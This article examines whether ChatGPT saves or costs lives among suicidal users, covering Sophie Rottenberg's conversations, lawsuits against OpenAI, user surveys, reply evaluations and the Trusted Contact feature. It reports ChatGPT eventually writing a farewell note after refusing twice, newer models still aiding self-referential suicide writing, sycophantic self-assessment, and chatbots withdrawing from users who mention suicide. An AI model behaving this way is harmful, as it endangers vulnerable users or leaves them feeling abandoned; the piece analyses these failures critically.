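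The 100 referrals may have helped less than one would expect from so many. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people call when a website or app shows them the number out of context.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died in February 2025. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found her conversations with ChatGPT. Her parents chose not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations with the US broadcaster NPR.

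Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes and cover letters, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). But she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, it recommended a therapist, a safety plan and 988, the US crisis line. She already had a therapist, who Reiley says had no idea she was suicidal. Her parents and best friend didn't know how bad things were either.

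Reiley told NPR that if her daughter Sophie hadn't had ChatGPT to talk to, more of her distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and "she might be alive today." This is plausible but uncertain. Reiley also describes Sophie as deeply ashamed of falling apart, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Sophie might have told her mother if she hadn't had ChatGPT, but she might also have told no one.

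*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that her situation was not unusual. It reports a survey of 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden others. The survey can't show whether they would otherwise have confided in someone.

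There is a separate criticism of the replies themselves. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to Sophie's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist, she said, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, and would have explored why Sophie didn't want to share them with anyone else. ChatGPT also refused twice to write a farewell note and then wrote one the third time she asked. (Other reports say it edited the note.)

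Reiley later gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her book about Sophie and asked it to judge its own conduct. It answered that an apology was warranted, but that its failures were not proof that it caused Sophie's death, as Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. This answer is poor evidence either way, because one of the main complaints about chatbots is that they tend to agree with their users.

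### The other lawsuits

Other families have sued OpenAI since the Raines did. PolitiFact describes the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas college student who died in July 2025. His family says his casual conversations with ChatGPT became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine also used. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* covers the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

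By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

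These cases can't show how often ChatGPT makes things worse. Altman's estimate comes to 78,000 deaths a year, and even if every private suit concerned a death, the suits would cover well under one in a thousand of those. The suits aren't a random sample either, because a family has to find the conversations, be disturbed by them and then find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. Sophie's family might never have known about Harry if her friend hadn't asked for the laptop, so there may be many similar deaths that nobody has connected with ChatGPT.

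Even a complete chat log leaves out what the person said to friends, read elsewhere or decided not to type. Wrongful death suits also wouldn't include anyone ChatGPT helped to stay alive.

### People who say it helped

Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved. He gave no number, but researchers have asked people what happened when they turned to chatbots in a crisis.

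Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. They recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and asked each to describe their most memorable instance. Participants turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. The researchers see turning to AI as a form of help-seeking, and so as a sign that the person is willing to do something positive.

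They also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. The researchers concluded that a good reply should make someone more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting another person, and reduce any intention to do harm. A chatbot that comforts someone through the night but leaves them no more likely to talk to another person only partly meets that standard.

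Everyone who took part in this study was alive, so it has the opposite problem from the lawsuits. The participants were also readers of a mental health charity's website, so they may have been unusually willing to look for help. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, though the paper does little to promote chatbots.

Varadarajan and colleagues had a larger sample and asked about harm as well as benefit. They started with 3.3 million Reddit posts, used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to concern both AI use and severe distress, and read some closely to decide what to ask in their survey. Benefits were common among the 202 respondents, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported relying on AI more and seeing more harmful behaviour from it. This doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots treat suicidal people worse, since someone who talks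 about suicide gives a chatbot more chances to respond badly than someone who talks about work stress.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. The figure covers all conversational chatbots, including ones that play a friend or partner, and it depends on what each teenager counted as encouragement.

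Someone who says that ChatGPT saved their life may well be right, but they can't know it any more than Reiley can know that her daughter would have lived. Most people who think about suicide survive, with or without a chatbot. ChatGPT's effect could also matter a great deal and still be far too small for a survey of 202 people to detect. Each week, 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so if ChatGPT prevented or caused one death for every 10,000 of them, there would be 120 fewer or 120 more deaths a week.

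### Tests of the replies

It is much easier to measure whether ChatGPT's replies have improved. OpenAI's October 2025 post, the source of the 0.15% figure, gives three results on suicide and self-harm for its updated GPT-5 model:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real conversations | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | An estimated 65% fewer that fell short of its guidelines |
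| More than 1,000 hard test conversations, scored automatically | The previous GPT-5 | 91% compliant, up from 77% |
| 630 replies in hard conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |

The 65% reduction is the only one of the three results that comes from real use, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so it could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The comparison with GPT-4o is the most relevant to the Raine and Shamblin cases, and it suggests that a better reply was at least technically possible.

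OpenAI wrote the guidelines that define a compliant reply, with advice from clinicians, but clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. When more than one of them rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

Transluce's evaluation, published in August 2026, is more independent and much broader. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

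The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and steered users towards human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so those models may have behaved somewhat differently in the public apps. When it compared current models in the apps and the developer interface, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that listed crisis resources.

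Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated someone's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested it was about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), helpful and harmful content increasingly appears in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then supply what they asked for. This resembles Whiteside's criticism of Harry and suggests that newer models still have a milder form of the same fault.

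Refusing to talk is also risky. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that chatbots that withdraw when users mention suicide may discourage them from seeking help or make them feel abandoned. A developer worried about lawsuits might be tempted to make its chatbot withdraw in this way.

### From better replies to fewer deaths

None of these results shows that fewer people died. Varadarajan and colleagues write that no evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict real-world safety or outcomes for high-risk users. Clinical trials measure what happens to people, but they have mostly tested specialised mental health chatbots and tend to exclude people in acute danger.

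Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would ignore good advice and then die. Harry's plan for Sophie included a therapist, a safety plan and a hotline number, and would probably score well on a simple checklist. Reiley says her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points". Harry also told her to see a therapist when she was already hiding her suicidal thoughts from one.

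In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets users name someone for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis, if that person agrees. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. This is gentler than calling the authorities, which Altman had suggested for some young people.

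OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that people can use another account, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to their distress. She would rather have a trained human join the conversation.

The people who most need such a feature may be the least likely to switch it on. Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted AI to escalate a crisis to other people. Sophie, who was hiding her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, might well have left it off. Parental alerts depend less on the teenager's wishes, but they have to arrive in time. In Common Sense Media's October 2026 test, they often came late or not at all. Even a timely alert helps only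 if a parent sees it and knows what to do.

### The missing conversations

Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died. In October 2026, Vanity Fair's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman about Sophie's death, and Altman answered even though an OpenAI publicist tried to move the interview on. As quoted in TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026), he asked whether OpenAI should give researchers people's private data "in some of their hardest moments". He said "probably not without their consent", then withdrew the "probably".

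He also said that OpenAI relies on expert opinion but that "experts also aren't sure what to do". Reiley replied a few days later in an essay for the magazine. Giacomazzo reports that she called his answer wrong and his argument about privacy "a little rich" coming from the technology industry. She wrote that researchers have been asking for exactly this kind of data.

The disagreements among OpenAI's own clinicians support Altman's point about the experts, but they are a reason to want more research. His rule on consent is also harder to apply than it sounds because, taken literally, it would rule out every user who died without having agreed in advance.

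There are ways around this. OpenAI could ask users whether researchers may study their chats after their death, much as people register to donate organs. It could accept consent from families. Some would surely give it, since Reiley has already given her daughter Sophie's log to a broadcaster. It could also let researchers study patterns without seeing the conversations, as it did for Transluce. Each option has drawbacks. For example, Sophie hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, and it isn't obvious that she would have wanted them to decide who could read her chats.

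Researchers with access to the chats of users who died by suicide could see how many mentioned suicide and what ChatGPT replied, which Altman could only guess at. To judge whether other replies would have saved them, researchers would also need similar conversations with people who survived. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because people in greater danger write different things and so get different replies.

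A fairer comparison would be to give randomly chosen users an updated model before the others and count the deaths in each group. Suicide is rare enough that detecting a 20% reduction among ordinary users would take roughly four million people in each group, followed for a year. ChatGPT is one of the few products with enough users for such a study. But OpenAI would have to match accounts to death records, which is a bigger intrusion on privacy than the one Altman refused. It would also have to make millions of people wait for a model it believed to be safer.
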